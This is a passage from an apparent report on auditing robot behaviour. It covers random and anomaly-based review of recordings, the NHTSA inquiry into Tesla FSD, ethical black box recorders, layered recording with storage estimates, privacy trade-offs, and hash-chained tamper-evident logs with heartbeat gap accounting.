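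The abstract calls the events "serious", but 227 of the 393 (58%) fall into the mildest of the study's five categories, temporary harm that required treatment. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the record-review tool, paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had links to it. The accuracy check covered only one of the three hospitals. It also relied on written records, so every method would have missed an injury that nobody wrote down.

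Later work supports the finding that voluntary reports miss most events, but the overall rate of harm is less certain. According to a 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, voluntary reporting finds about 4% as many events as record review with triggers. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) notes that reported rates vary widely between studies. This variation may come partly from differences between hospitals and partly from how reviewers work.

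A review cited in the Estonian paper found that reviewers agreed in 83 to 94% of cases, with an average kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance alone to 1 for perfect agreement. When events are rare, the percentage can make agreement look better than it is. If two people each marked 5 of 100 robot hours at random, they would still agree on about 90 hours, nearly all of them unmarked. People auditing robots should therefore report kappa as well as the percentage.

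The factor of ten doesn't apply to robots. Hospital staff write notes about every patient, and an injury often leads to a test or treatment that they record. A robot that blocks a fire door for half a minute causes no such follow-up. Voluntary reports also depend on busy people choosing to write them, whereas a robot's triggers run all the time. The triggers might catch a much larger share of events, or a smaller share if nobody wrote a suitable rule.

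The study's design does carry over to robots. An auditor can pick random periods of operation, have trained people check them thoroughly, and then count how many of the events they found had also set off the triggers. Hospitals can do this continuously. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital where reviewers checked 20 random records every month from 2009 to 2012. That came to only 960 records, but a steady sample like this can show whether the rate of adverse events is changing, even if staff become more or less willing to report them.

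### Searching for unusual behaviour

Random review is good at finding things that happen often. If robots block a doorway in 5% of hours, a review of 99 random hours has a 99.4% chance of including an example. But if a robot does something dangerous once in 5,000 hours, the same review has a 2% chance of including it. To find such rare events, an auditor can have software search the complete recordings for anything unusual and show the results to a person.

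One way to do this is to divide the recordings into 30-second windows, which gives 1.2 million windows for the ten hospital robots. For each window, the software calculates measurements such as the average speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the difference between the commanded and actual wheel movement. It converts each measurement into a number of standard deviations from the average, so that metres and metres per second become comparable. It then scores each window by its distance from the ten windows most similar to it, so a window with no close matches gets a high score. The highest-scoring 0.1% gives reviewers 1,200 windows to check, or ten hours of recordings.

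Even a search without fixed rules depends on what somebody decided to measure. A robot whose wheels don't turn despite a command would probably score high. A robot standing in a fire door might not, because these three measurements would be much the same if it stood anywhere else. Adding the robot's position on the map, or how long it has stood still, would make this case easier to find.

Aviation provides an early example. Airlines traditionally checked flight recordings for exceedances, such as an approach flown faster than a set limit. From the 2000s, NASA researchers developed software that instead looked for flights unlike most others, including those on which pilots had used cockpit switches in an unusual order. Experts still had to decide which of these involved a safety problem, since a pilot may have a good reason to do something unusual.

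The robot detector that Xu and colleagues presented in 2025 scores unfamiliar situations in a similar way. It runs while the robot works, but an auditor could apply the same kind of score to stored data. Its balanced accuracy of about 74% on a real robot is too low to replace a human reviewer, and the detector may flag harmless changes. For example, if the hospital robots started work on a new ward, ordinary trips through it might get the highest scores. The auditor would then do better to compare each window only with others from the same ward.

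Like that detector, this kind of search can miss bad behaviour that happens often, because frequent behaviour looks normal. Random review would quickly find a robot that blocks the same fire door 20 times a day, so it makes sense to use both methods.

An auditor can't estimate a rate from the top-ranked events alone, because the software selected them for being unusual. But the auditor can use the ranking like a set of triggers, with reviewers checking all of the highest-scoring windows and a random 1% of the rest. Each event found in the random sample counts as 100. A poor ranking makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

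### The reviewers' time

Someone has to watch all these recordings. One person watching at normal speed for six hours a day would need about 17 working days for the 99 random hours in the example. To show with the rule of three that an event happens less than once in 10,000 hours, reviewers would need to watch 30,000 hours without seeing one, which would take one person 5,000 working days, or more than 20 years. Reviewers could speed through the hours in which a robot stands still, but they would probably miss more events, and the auditor would have to measure how many more.

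Investigating unflagged behaviour can take a lot of work even when nobody watches random recordings. For example, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla cars in October 2025 because of complaints, crash reports and media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). The inquiry covers about 2.88 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) and violations such as driving through red lights.

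In December, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which mentions 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports that might be relevant. The agency asked Tesla for every complaint, field report, claim and lawsuit about such violations, and for a detailed description of how the company searched for them. It also asked how many miles the cars had driven each month with FSD switched on, which is needed to turn the number of violations into a rate.

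Tesla searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated records, so employees had to read them one by one. On 12 January 2026, 8,313 records still needed review, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said it could process about 300 a day, which means about 28 days of work, and asked for five more weeks. The memo doesn't include the number of records already read or the number found to describe a violation.

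Reading the records took less time than gathering details about the relevant incidents. For each incident, NHTSA wanted details such as the software version, the alerts the driver received and how far the car had driven with FSD. Tesla expected to process ten incidents a week. If only 1% of the 8,313 records had each described a separate violation, those 83 incidents would have taken about eight weeks.

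Tesla also had to find the vehicle data and video for each incident and convert them into readable files. NHTSA noted in a February memo of the same title that Tesla could not start on this until it had a complete list of incidents. In early March, NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks to gather its own studies of the problem and the changes it had made to the software. Later that month, NHTSA and Tesla settled on dates for the crash cases. Tesla would send the agreed data where they were available and a written account where they were not. In April, half a year after the inquiry began, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations.

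Some of this delay had little to do with the records. Tesla cited the holidays and two other large NHTSA requests it had to answer at the same time, and said the workload affected the quality of its responses. The company also had an interest in asking for more time. But its estimate of 300 records a day seems plausible for people who have to read each one and decide whether it is relevant.

The search is also limited to violations that somebody described in words, and more staff would not change that. If a car drives through a red light at an empty junction and the driver doesn't report it, there is no complaint to find, even if the car's data show the colour of the light. NHTSA did ask for incidents that Tesla had identified through internal processes, which might include some found in vehicle data.

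NHTSA has asked Tesla to link its own reports to the matching complaints and crash reports at the agency. An analyst could then count the overlap between the two lists and use it to estimate the total number of incidents, including those on neither list. The estimate would probably be too low, since a driver who is upset enough to complain to NHTSA is also more likely than others to complain to Tesla.

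Software can do part of the reading. In the study of Sentry's dive reports, the researchers only had to settle the roughly one third of categorisations on which the two language models disagreed. But both models could make the same mistake, and people who checked only the disagreements would miss it.

An auditor can deal with this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the clips the software dismissed. Suppose the software dismisses 9,000 of 10,000 clips. Reviewers check the remaining 1,000 and a random 90 of the dismissed ones. If they find two touches among the 90, the software probably missed around 200 and needs to improve before anyone relies on it.

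## A recorder for the whole operating day

Random review needs recordings, and the hospital robot keeps detailed data for less than half of its day. Recording everything would solve this, but the hospital would collect hours of video of patients every day, and nobody would have time to watch most of it. Reviewers can answer many of the same questions with a recorder that keeps a little information about the whole day and video from selected parts.

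### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka first proposed the ethical black box in 2017. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder can be a program in the robot's controller or a separate program that connects to the robot over a network. It collects the sensor, motor and decision data described earlier, ideally with the reasons for each decision.

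Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. The researchers would also like robots to use the record to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read from the recorder.

The draft specifies three types of record:

- A single metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details. The serial number and the operator's name are optional.
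- A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Robot data records, which make up most of the storage, hold what the robot measured, decided and did.

The recorder stores robot data records in a fixed number of slots. Once the slots are full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The draft has no rule that protects important records, so an investigator has to reach the recorder before those records are overwritten.

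Each robot data record contains the date and time, the robot's own clock reading in case the two clocks disagree, and a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the record's contents to reveal accidental damage. The fields for motor commands, actual positions, touch, acceleration, sound, camera images, typed or spoken commands, and decisions are all optional. This lets the standard fit very different robots, but a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. The draft's own example, for a small two-wheeled robot, includes the wheel positions but not the commands, so an investigator couldn't check whether the wheels had moved as commanded. Manufacturers can add their own fields, and would need to do so to record the software version and operating mode.

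The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default. A robot moving at one metre per second would cover two metres between records. If it pressed against a patient for half a second, the recorder would have a one in four chance of taking a reading during the contact. The recorder could avoid missing contacts by logging them as they happen, as the draft already does for users' commands. The draft also suggests saving a camera image every ten seconds or less often. That is too slow to capture most touches, but at ten-second intervals a robot that stood in a fire door for half a minute would appear there in about three images.

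*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. A hospital using it would have to decide how long the storage should last and what should happen when a sensor fails.

### A separate box for hospital robots

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, describe a recorder for ROPOD, a European project whose robots move beds and trolleys around a hospital. They designed it as a separate device with its own power supply, so it can keep recording if the robot's battery fails, which would stop a program in the robot's controller.

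The prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on a memory card. Robots have no common way of passing data between their parts, so the device uses a separate filter for each source. Each filter converts the data to a common format, adds a timestamp if the data has none, and saves the result. A configuration file lists the sources, the variables and the maximum rate at which to save them. To fit the recorder to a new robot, an engineer would ideally only have to edit this file and write filters for any new kinds of source.

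The filters can also discard readings that have hardly changed. This saves space, but it leaves the same ambiguous gaps as in Klein and Jeong's robot table. A filter that discards small changes in motor current might discard the only sign of a light touch.

The project planned to copy the data to a central server after each mission, once the robot returned to its charging station. The hospital's network did not reach every area, so the robots could not send everything live. Mitrevski and colleagues had tested the system only in a laboratory that imitated the hospital. They still had to run long trials to find out how much storage it would need, and they recommend a larger solid-state drive for anyone who wants to record camera images.

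### Three staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft standard, tested its recorders by staging accidents and having people investigate them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the first staged accident, based on the story of Rose and her assistance robot. Volunteers would play the witnesses without knowing in advance what had happened to her. Investigators from outside the research team would then have one day to work out the cause from the recorder's data and the witnesses' statements.

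The project ran a pilot in April 2022 with a Pepper robot and five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Two investigators from Oxford examined the robot, the scene and the data, and interviewed the witnesses, whose memories were not always reliable. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that new investigators did the same at the full event that July. In June 2023, investigators examined a scenario in which a toy robot dog had begun to behave differently towards a girl who had become attached to it. They found out why the dog's behaviour had changed, and a software virus was one of the causes of the girl's distress. This time the team staged only the investigation, because they did not want to act out psychological harm to a child.

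The third accident, in February 2024, is the most useful for recorder design because some of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The recorder took 12 readings a second from the frame and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop. Six covered the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

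As part of the scenario, the project team cut the frame's power. All the readings dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that a power failure had contributed to Paul's accident. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. But a fault had kept the recorder from receiving muscle data that day, so the investigators could not rule out a push.

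The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure. In the discussion afterwards, however, the participants realised a fault in the recorder could also produce zeros. They recommended a heartbeat, a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also found the muscle data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot or replay the recording. They wished they had looked at the data before interviewing the witnesses, although they saw a risk that a persuasive log could mislead them.

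These exercises reasonably support the claim that recorder data help investigators, but they don't show how much, because the project did not have other investigators try the same case without the data. Some of the investigators also had close ties to the project. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the project's 2020 framework for investigating robot accidents. A further limit for auditors is that everyone knew an accident had happened, so the exercises could not test whether anyone would find an unreported event.

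### Newer proposals

Most of the more recent work also focuses on accidents. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its record as a successor to the ethical black box for systems in which several autonomous agents act for different parties. The record is meant to establish which agents caused a harmful outcome and how much each contributed. *Embodied AI* (2025) calls for standards that would require robots to record their sensor input, and if possible their reasoning, in the minutes before an adverse event. If a robot blocked a fire door every day without consequences, there would be no adverse event, and a recorder built to such a standard would save nothing.

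Training data has a similar gap. According to *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026), the meaningful unit of humanoid data is the episode, which leaves no obvious place for an hour a robot spends standing in a corridor.

Some proposals go further. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, argues that the most important data for making robots deployable may be systematic logs of failures, human interventions, maintenance, near misses and problems after updates. He wants these logs to rely on measurements where possible, not only on labels people add later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for logs of "unsafe successes". A delivery that blocks a fire door would be one example. Its list also includes the software version, the hardware configuration, the actions the software proposed and the actions the robot carried out.

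### Four layers

No single kind of recording can do all this at a reasonable cost, but a recorder can combine four:

| Layer | What it stores | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous record | Motion, commands, contacts, operating mode, software version and human interventions | Time outside episodes leaves no detailed record |
| Triggered video | Full video from before and after an event that meets a rule | Motion data reveal a collision but not what the robot hit |
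| Random video | Full video from times chosen by chance | Nobody wrote a rule for the behaviour |
| Gap entries | Start, end and cause of every interruption | A broken recorder looks like a quiet day |

The continuous recorder runs whenever the robot has power, including between tasks and during charging. It stores the commands and the actual movements. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* recommends also recording the state of the robot's behaviour software over time, which would show what the robot was trying to do.

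The operating mode matters because a person may be in control. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* reports that NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, works on its own roughly 60 to 70% of the time and is controlled by a remote operator the rest of the time. If NEO broke a vase, an auditor would need to know the mode to decide whether to examine the software or the operator's actions. The software version is just as important after an update, as the school bus cases showed.

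Human interventions include emergency stops, takeovers, and pushing the robot while its motors are slack. A nurse who moves a robot out of a doorway has noticed a problem, even if she never reports it. But staff may stop pressing the emergency button if they expect managers to use the record against them. At airlines, according to the 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues, a separate safety team usually holds the information and does not pass it on for disciplinary purposes. A hospital could adopt the same rule.

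The triggered video works as before, and the random video can come from the same ring buffer. The software divides the day into 30-second windows and keeps each one with a 1% probability. A ten-hour day has 1,200 windows, so the software keeps 12 on average, or six minutes of video. The selection must not depend on what the robot is doing, and people near the robot shouldn't be able to tell when it is keeping video, or they might behave differently. If the disk fills up, the software must not delete random clips to make room for triggered ones, because that would remove more random clips on days with many alarms.

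Gap entries need a heartbeat, ideally two. The robot sends one to the recorder every second, and the recorder writes one of its own. If only the robot's heartbeat stops, the robot or the connection has failed. If both stop, the recorder itself has failed or lost power. It can't write anything at that moment, but when it restarts it can compare its last heartbeat with a battery-powered clock and add an entry such as:

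10:42:10 to 10:49:30, all data, recorder restarted, cause unknown

Each sensor needs the same treatment, since a robot can keep moving with one camera unplugged. In the exoskeleton exercise, an entry recording that the muscle sensors were not connected would have saved the investigators from having to discover it. A heartbeat also makes it safer to store only changes, because an auditor can see that the logger was running even when it wrote no new values. Detecting whether somebody later removed entries requires a separate way to reveal tampering.

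### How much storage this takes

A humanoid robot produces more data than a delivery robot on wheels, so it is a harder test. Suppose the hospital's new humanoid has four cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video per second. Together they produce 20 megabits, or 2.5 megabytes, per second. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds:

2.5 MB × 36,000 = 90 GB

The robot has 30 joints. For each, the recorder stores the commanded position, the actual position, the speed and the motor current, using four bytes per value, 100 times a second:

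30 × 4 × 4 bytes × 100 × 36,000 = 1.7 GB

A random 1% of the video adds 0.9 GB, so the two layers that run regardless of events need 2.6 GB, or about 3% of the space for full video. Six triggered 30-second clips add 0.45 GB. Contacts, modes, versions, interventions and heartbeats need far less, since a 50-byte entry every second would come to 1.8 MB a day.

The layered record therefore takes up about 3.1 GB a day. A one-terabyte disk could hold 11 days of full video or about 325 days of the layered record. Over a connection of 20 megabits per second, a day of full video would take ten hours to upload, as long as the working day, and the layered record about 20 minutes.

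A hospital with one robot could afford enough disks to keep full video for a few weeks. A year of full video from 100 robots would take up about 3,300 terabytes, compared with 112 for the layered record. The layered record's bigger benefits are probably that it takes less time to review and captures fewer people on camera.

The maker can adjust these numbers. Saving joint data ten times a second would reduce its size from 1.7 GB to 0.17 GB, but would miss short jolts. Saving a still image every ten seconds, with each image taking 307,200 bytes as in the draft standard's example, would add at least 1.1 GB per camera. Saving ten flat laser scans a second, each with 1,000 two-byte distances, would add 0.7 GB and show how close the robot came to objects and people's legs.

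### What only images can show

The continuous record can show that the robot was in the fire doorway, provided the robot knew its position and the map marks the door. It can also show that the robot stood there for 30 seconds because its path was blocked, but not whether porters were waving it through or a patient in a wheelchair was waiting behind it.

Contacts are harder still, because the joint data may show a sudden rise in motor current when the robot's arm meets resistance, but the rise looks similar whether the arm has hit a cupboard or a person. An auditor needs to know who or what the arm hit, as well as the force.

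Some behaviour hardly shows in the robot's movements. The robot may pass a confused patient at its normal speed and distance and still terrify them. It may drip disinfectant on the floor or carry an uncovered sample past visitors. A record of wheel speeds also could not have shown that the remote agent in Austin was wrong about the school bus's lights.

If a patient complains about something that happened at 3:10 p.m. and no trigger fired, an auditor has only about a 1% chance of finding it on video, because the recorder keeps a random 1% sample. The auditor can still learn from the sample how often similar events happen, using the estimators described earlier. A hospital that also wants to settle individual complaints needs to keep more video for at least a few days.

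### Testing the recorder with planted events

After specifying all four layers, a maker can test whether they work most directly by staging events and checking whether they are detected and recorded. In Badalona, a participant did this informally by lying on the floor, and the robot did not detect it. The power cut in the exoskeleton exercise was a planned test, and the recorder captured it. For safety, the team cut the power when Paul wasn't moving a box, so the test could not show what the data would look like if the frame failed under load.

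A more systematic test of the hospital robots could work like this:

1. Choose the kinds of event, such as light touches, blocked fire doors, pushes by staff and unplugged cameras.
2. Draw the times, places and robots at random, and don't tell the reviewers.
3. Stage each event safely. A padded dummy arm with a force sensor can stand in for a patient, and somebody must be ready to move a robot out of a fire door.
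4. Film the event with a separate camera whose clock matches the recorder's, and note the exact time.
5. Keep full video from the robots on test days, because the random layer would capture only about one planted touch in a hundred.
6. Compare the list of planted events with the record, the flags and the reviewers' findings.

The last step gives three separate shares. An event counts as recorded if somebody who knows the time can recognise it in the continuous record. It counts as flagged if a trigger fired. To measure the share that reviewers find, the hospital mixes video of the planted events with ordinary clips and asks them to mark anything unusual. The following results are invented:

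| Staged event | Number | Recorded | Flagged | Found on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch on a dummy arm | 50 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Robot standing in a fire door | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The two rows need different fixes. The triggers caught 10% of the light touches, and 20 of the 50 touches left no recognisable trace in the motion data, so the robot probably needs better contact sensors. The blocked doors were all in the record, but no rule covered them, and the reviewers mostly saw a robot standing still and moved on. The hospital could fix that by adding a rule about mapped doorways and giving the reviewers better instructions.

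These results also show how the layers work together. If reviewers watch every triggered clip and the random 1%, they will find a light touch in one of two ways:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8.7%

So reviewers would still miss about nine in ten light touches, but the hospital can estimate how many there were because it now knows roughly what share the reviewers miss.

Fifty events give only a rough estimate. Five flags out of 50 are compatible with a true share of about 3 to 22%. No flag appeared for the fire doors, but the rule of three still puts the upper limit at about 6%. The test also covers only problems that someone thought to stage. The robot's software may not recognise a dummy arm as a patient, so the robot may approach it differently.

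The hospital should test whether the log records gaps in the same way, by unplugging a camera or the recorder for five minutes and checking whether the gap appears in the log. It should repeat the whole test after each software update, because an update may change a threshold or switch off a data source. It must also mark the planted events in its records, or they will end up in the accident statistics and perhaps in the training data.

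### The privacy objection

A recorder with cameras captures images of people who may not have agreed to be recorded, and those images can leak. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken pictures in people's homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. Workers who labelled the images for training had shared some of them in online groups. iRobot said the vacuums were special development models and that the people using them had agreed to the recording. Random review carries a similar risk because it also requires people to look at images.

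Home robots continue to raise privacy problems. *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* (Godwin, 2026) describes a flaw in DJI's Romo that exposed about 7,000 robot vacuums. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics offers a humanoid cleaner, which a person controls remotely, for $30 a visit. The robot films the flat and the residents to train AI models, and customers can't switch this off during the cleaning, according to *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* (Antipov, 2026). 1X gives customers more control over its robot, NEO. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that an employee can see and hear through NEO only in sessions the owner has requested, and that owners can opt out of some data sharing.

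The best-documented case involves the G1, the Unitree humanoid from the kicking video. Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics monitored one in September 2025. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that it connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up and sent data on its physical state and surroundings every 300 seconds, without telling the user. The researchers captured the data just before the robot encrypted it, so their copy is good evidence of what the robot sent.

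The evidence about sound and video is weaker. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a shorter paper on the same robot, found that the G1 continuously captured sound through two microphones and had software for streaming camera images to the cloud. But the researchers say their inspection was too limited to confirm that the robot sent either the sound or the images. Some later accounts leave out this caveat. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, for example, summarises the allegation as regular transmission of audio, video and location. It also reports that Unitree disputes the account and says it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

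Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for security and network problems in its robots, in a statement quoted in Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Alias Robotics maintains in *Insecure Humanoids* that the fixes were minor and the transmissions continue. Alias Robotics sells robot security, so it has an interest in the matter too, but other researchers could check the claim by monitoring a robot running the current software.

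Sending data to the maker doesn't necessarily make a robot easier to audit. A robot that sends one message every 300 seconds sends 120 in a ten-hour day. These messages could reveal a lot about a building and when people use it, but would probably not show the robot brushing past somebody. If only the maker receives them, the owner can't use them for an audit. A recorder that keeps its data in the building could provide far better evidence and expose people less.

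### What each protection costs

With local sealed storage, the robot encrypts its video and keeps it on board or in the building. The hospital could require two keys to open it, one held by its own safety team and the other by a patient representative. This protects against curious employees and most remote attacks. But a fire or a serious crash could destroy the only copy, and the maker could not search the whole fleet for a fault that appears once in each hospital. If people may open the video only after an accident, it also won't reveal unflagged behaviour, so the rules need to let an auditor open the random clips too.

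Blurring hides faces or whole bodies before anyone sees the video. A reviewer can usually still see a robot blocking a door, but a blurred face no longer shows pain or fear, and blurring the whole body may hide exactly where the robot touched the person. The software can also miss a face or blur something important by mistake, and nobody can correct this if the robot deletes the original. Keeping the original sealed for a month would leave time to check doubtful cases, but it could leak during that month.

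Short retention limits how much a thief could take at once, but it also deletes recordings of problems that people notice late. With a one-week limit, Austin's school district would have lost its August videos of Waymo cars before it started looking for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests a compromise for software agents, in which incident reports contain redacted logs and investigators can ask for more complete ones. A hospital could also compromise by deleting ordinary video after a month but keeping the motion record for a year, which would take about 630 GB per robot.

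The data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process only the personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. At its strictest, the principle can leave no data to check a verdict against, as with the fall alarms in Badalona. It is also hard to reconcile with the search for unexpected behaviour, because nobody can predict which images will matter.

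Estimating how often the robot touches or endangers people is a specific purpose, and a random 1% of the video may be enough for it. The hospital can then explain why it needs that much and no more. It would still have to justify the cameras and tell patients and staff about them. It could exclude toilets and treatment rooms, but the auditor would then have to state that the estimate doesn't cover those rooms.

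Recording in homes requires more caution. Six minutes of random video a day adds up to 36.5 hours a year from inside one household. The motion record is less intrusive, but it can still show when people get up and when they are away. A reasonable default might be to keep both the video and the motion record in the home and send the maker only daily totals, such as the number of contacts and gaps. Residents could watch the random clips and delete any they didn't want an auditor to see. Each deletion would leave a gap entry, so the auditor would know, for example, that 3 of 12 clips were missing, but not whether the robot had done something wrong in them.

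## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

The hospital robot's recorder adds a gap entry after every interruption, but someone with access to the disk could delete that entry or edit the collision record next to it. An auditor therefore has to consider three ways a log can be wrong or incomplete. Somebody may have altered a record, for example by changing a distance of 4 centimetres to 40, or removed one. The robot may also never have written the record, because the recorder was off or no sensor responded.

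Well-established cryptography can reveal changes to a log, and can also reveal deletions if someone outside holds a small piece of data. To detect a record the robot never wrote, an auditor has to compare the log with another source, such as the time the robot had power or another device's records.

### A chain of five records

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed size, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

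h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash stored beside the record. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for software agents, traces this technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the records are the robot's distances from the nearest person.

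| Record | Distance (cm) | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 37 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 85 | 37 × 120 + 85 = 4,525 | 525 |
| 3 | 4 | 37 × 525 + 4 = 19,429 | 429 |
| 4 | 60 | 37 × 429 + 60 = 15,933 | 933 |
| 5 | 110 | 37 × 933 + 110 = 34,631 | 631 |

If somebody changes the 4 to 40, the calculation for record 3 gives 465, which doesn't match the stored 429. If they delete record 3, the auditor's software calculates the hash of record 4 from that of record 2. It gets 37 × 525 + 60 = 19,485, or 485, but the stored hash is 933. (The toy function offers no real security, since changing the 4 to 1,004 would leave the hash at 429.)

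If somebody instead cuts records 3, 4 and 5 off the end, the two remaining records still have the correct hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI tools that design genomes, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so its software can compare the log with an entry count and a hash stored elsewhere. In the example, anyone who had noted down "five records, latest hash 631" would see that the log was now too short.

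Someone who controls the machine can also rebuild the chain. They remove record 3, recalculate the hashes of the last two records as 485 and 55, and renumber them. The log now has four records and passes every internal check, with no sign that the robot came within 4 centimetres of a patient. Again, only a comparison with the outside copy of the hash reveals the deletion.

Engineers call a copy of the log's latest hash, stored outside the robot, an anchor. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a robot that sent one every minute of a ten-hour day would send about 19 kilobytes. An intruder who took over the robot at 3 p.m. could then rewrite at most the previous minute of its log undetected. But an anchor can't show that a record was accurate when it was written. If the robot's software records 40 instead of 4, the hashes will still match.

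Whoever holds the anchors could also show one version of the log to the hospital and another to a regulator. *NovaFabric* deals with this by having several independent witnesses sign each anchor before anyone accepts it.

A secret key offers some protection without an outside party. If the software needs the key to calculate each hash, someone who can write to the disk but lacks the key can't rebuild the chain. Some systems replace the key as the log grows, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that such schemes require careful key management. These schemes wouldn't stop a maker that kept a copy of the first key.

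### What a chain costs

In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a hash-chained log on 103 simulated recordings of the Unitree G1, the humanoid from the kicking video. The log stores changes in a robot's internal model of its surroundings, such as a cup now being inside a cabinet. The software detected all 412 errors that Li introduced, and the log took up 1.72% more space than a plain one.

Adding 500 records one by one took 52 seconds, because the software checked the entire existing chain before each addition. Li acknowledges that this is too slow for a robot that produces data at a high rate. It should be easy to fix, since checking the finished chain took only 0.14 seconds, and a program that stores the last hash it verified doesn't have to recheck the whole chain each time. Li leaves open how to recover when an interruption cuts off the last write, as could well happen if a collision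 disconnects the battery.

Hashing can be done without a powerful computer. The system in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* processes more than 130,000 entries a second and needs less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. It arranges the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers the whole log. To prove that one record belongs to a log of 100,000, the hospital would need to show only that record and about 17 hashes. An investigator could then check the record of a collision without seeing what the robot recorded about other patients.

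A hash chain also lets the hospital delete video after a month. If the chain contains the hash of each clip instead of the clip itself, it will still pass its checks once the video is gone. If a copy of a clip turns up later, comparing its hash with the one in the chain will show whether it matches the original.

### Heartbeats and a time ledger

A chain protects only the records that reached it. Each sensor can number its messages so that losses on the way can be detected. If the recorder receives message 4,116 and then message 4,118, one is missing. The sensor has to assign these numbers, because a recorder that numbered messages on arrival would label the second one 4,117, leaving no gap.

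When a sensor stops sending, a gap in the sequence numbers appears only if it starts again. If the sensor also sends a regular heartbeat, a missing heartbeat shows within seconds that it has stopped. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes messaging software that includes both sequence numbers and heartbeats. The software still reduced the delay between perception and decision on a production-ready self-driving vehicle, so these checks seem practical on a moving robot.

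Heartbeats should go into the hash chain with everything else. Otherwise, somebody who deletes ten minutes of records can fill the hole with 600 invented heartbeats. They also let an auditor check the whole day with a simple time ledger:

powered time = recorded time + declared gaps

Any difference between the robot's powered time and the time its log accounts for is unexplained. Something other than the recorder, such as the battery's controller, must measure powered time, because a recorder can't count the time it was off.

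On a ten-hour day, the hospital robot's battery controller should show 36,000 seconds of power. Suppose the new recorder's log contains 35,200 heartbeats, one per second, and the gap entry from 10:42:10 to 10:49:30. The table below compares this with the robot's original set-up, which kept detailed data only for episodes and triggered clips and made no gap entries.

| Recorder | Powered | Recorded | Declared gaps | Unexplained |
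|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes and clips only | 10 h | 4 h 3 min | 0 | 5 h 57 min |
| Continuous motion record | 10 h | 9 h 46 min 40 s | 7 min 20 s | 6 min |

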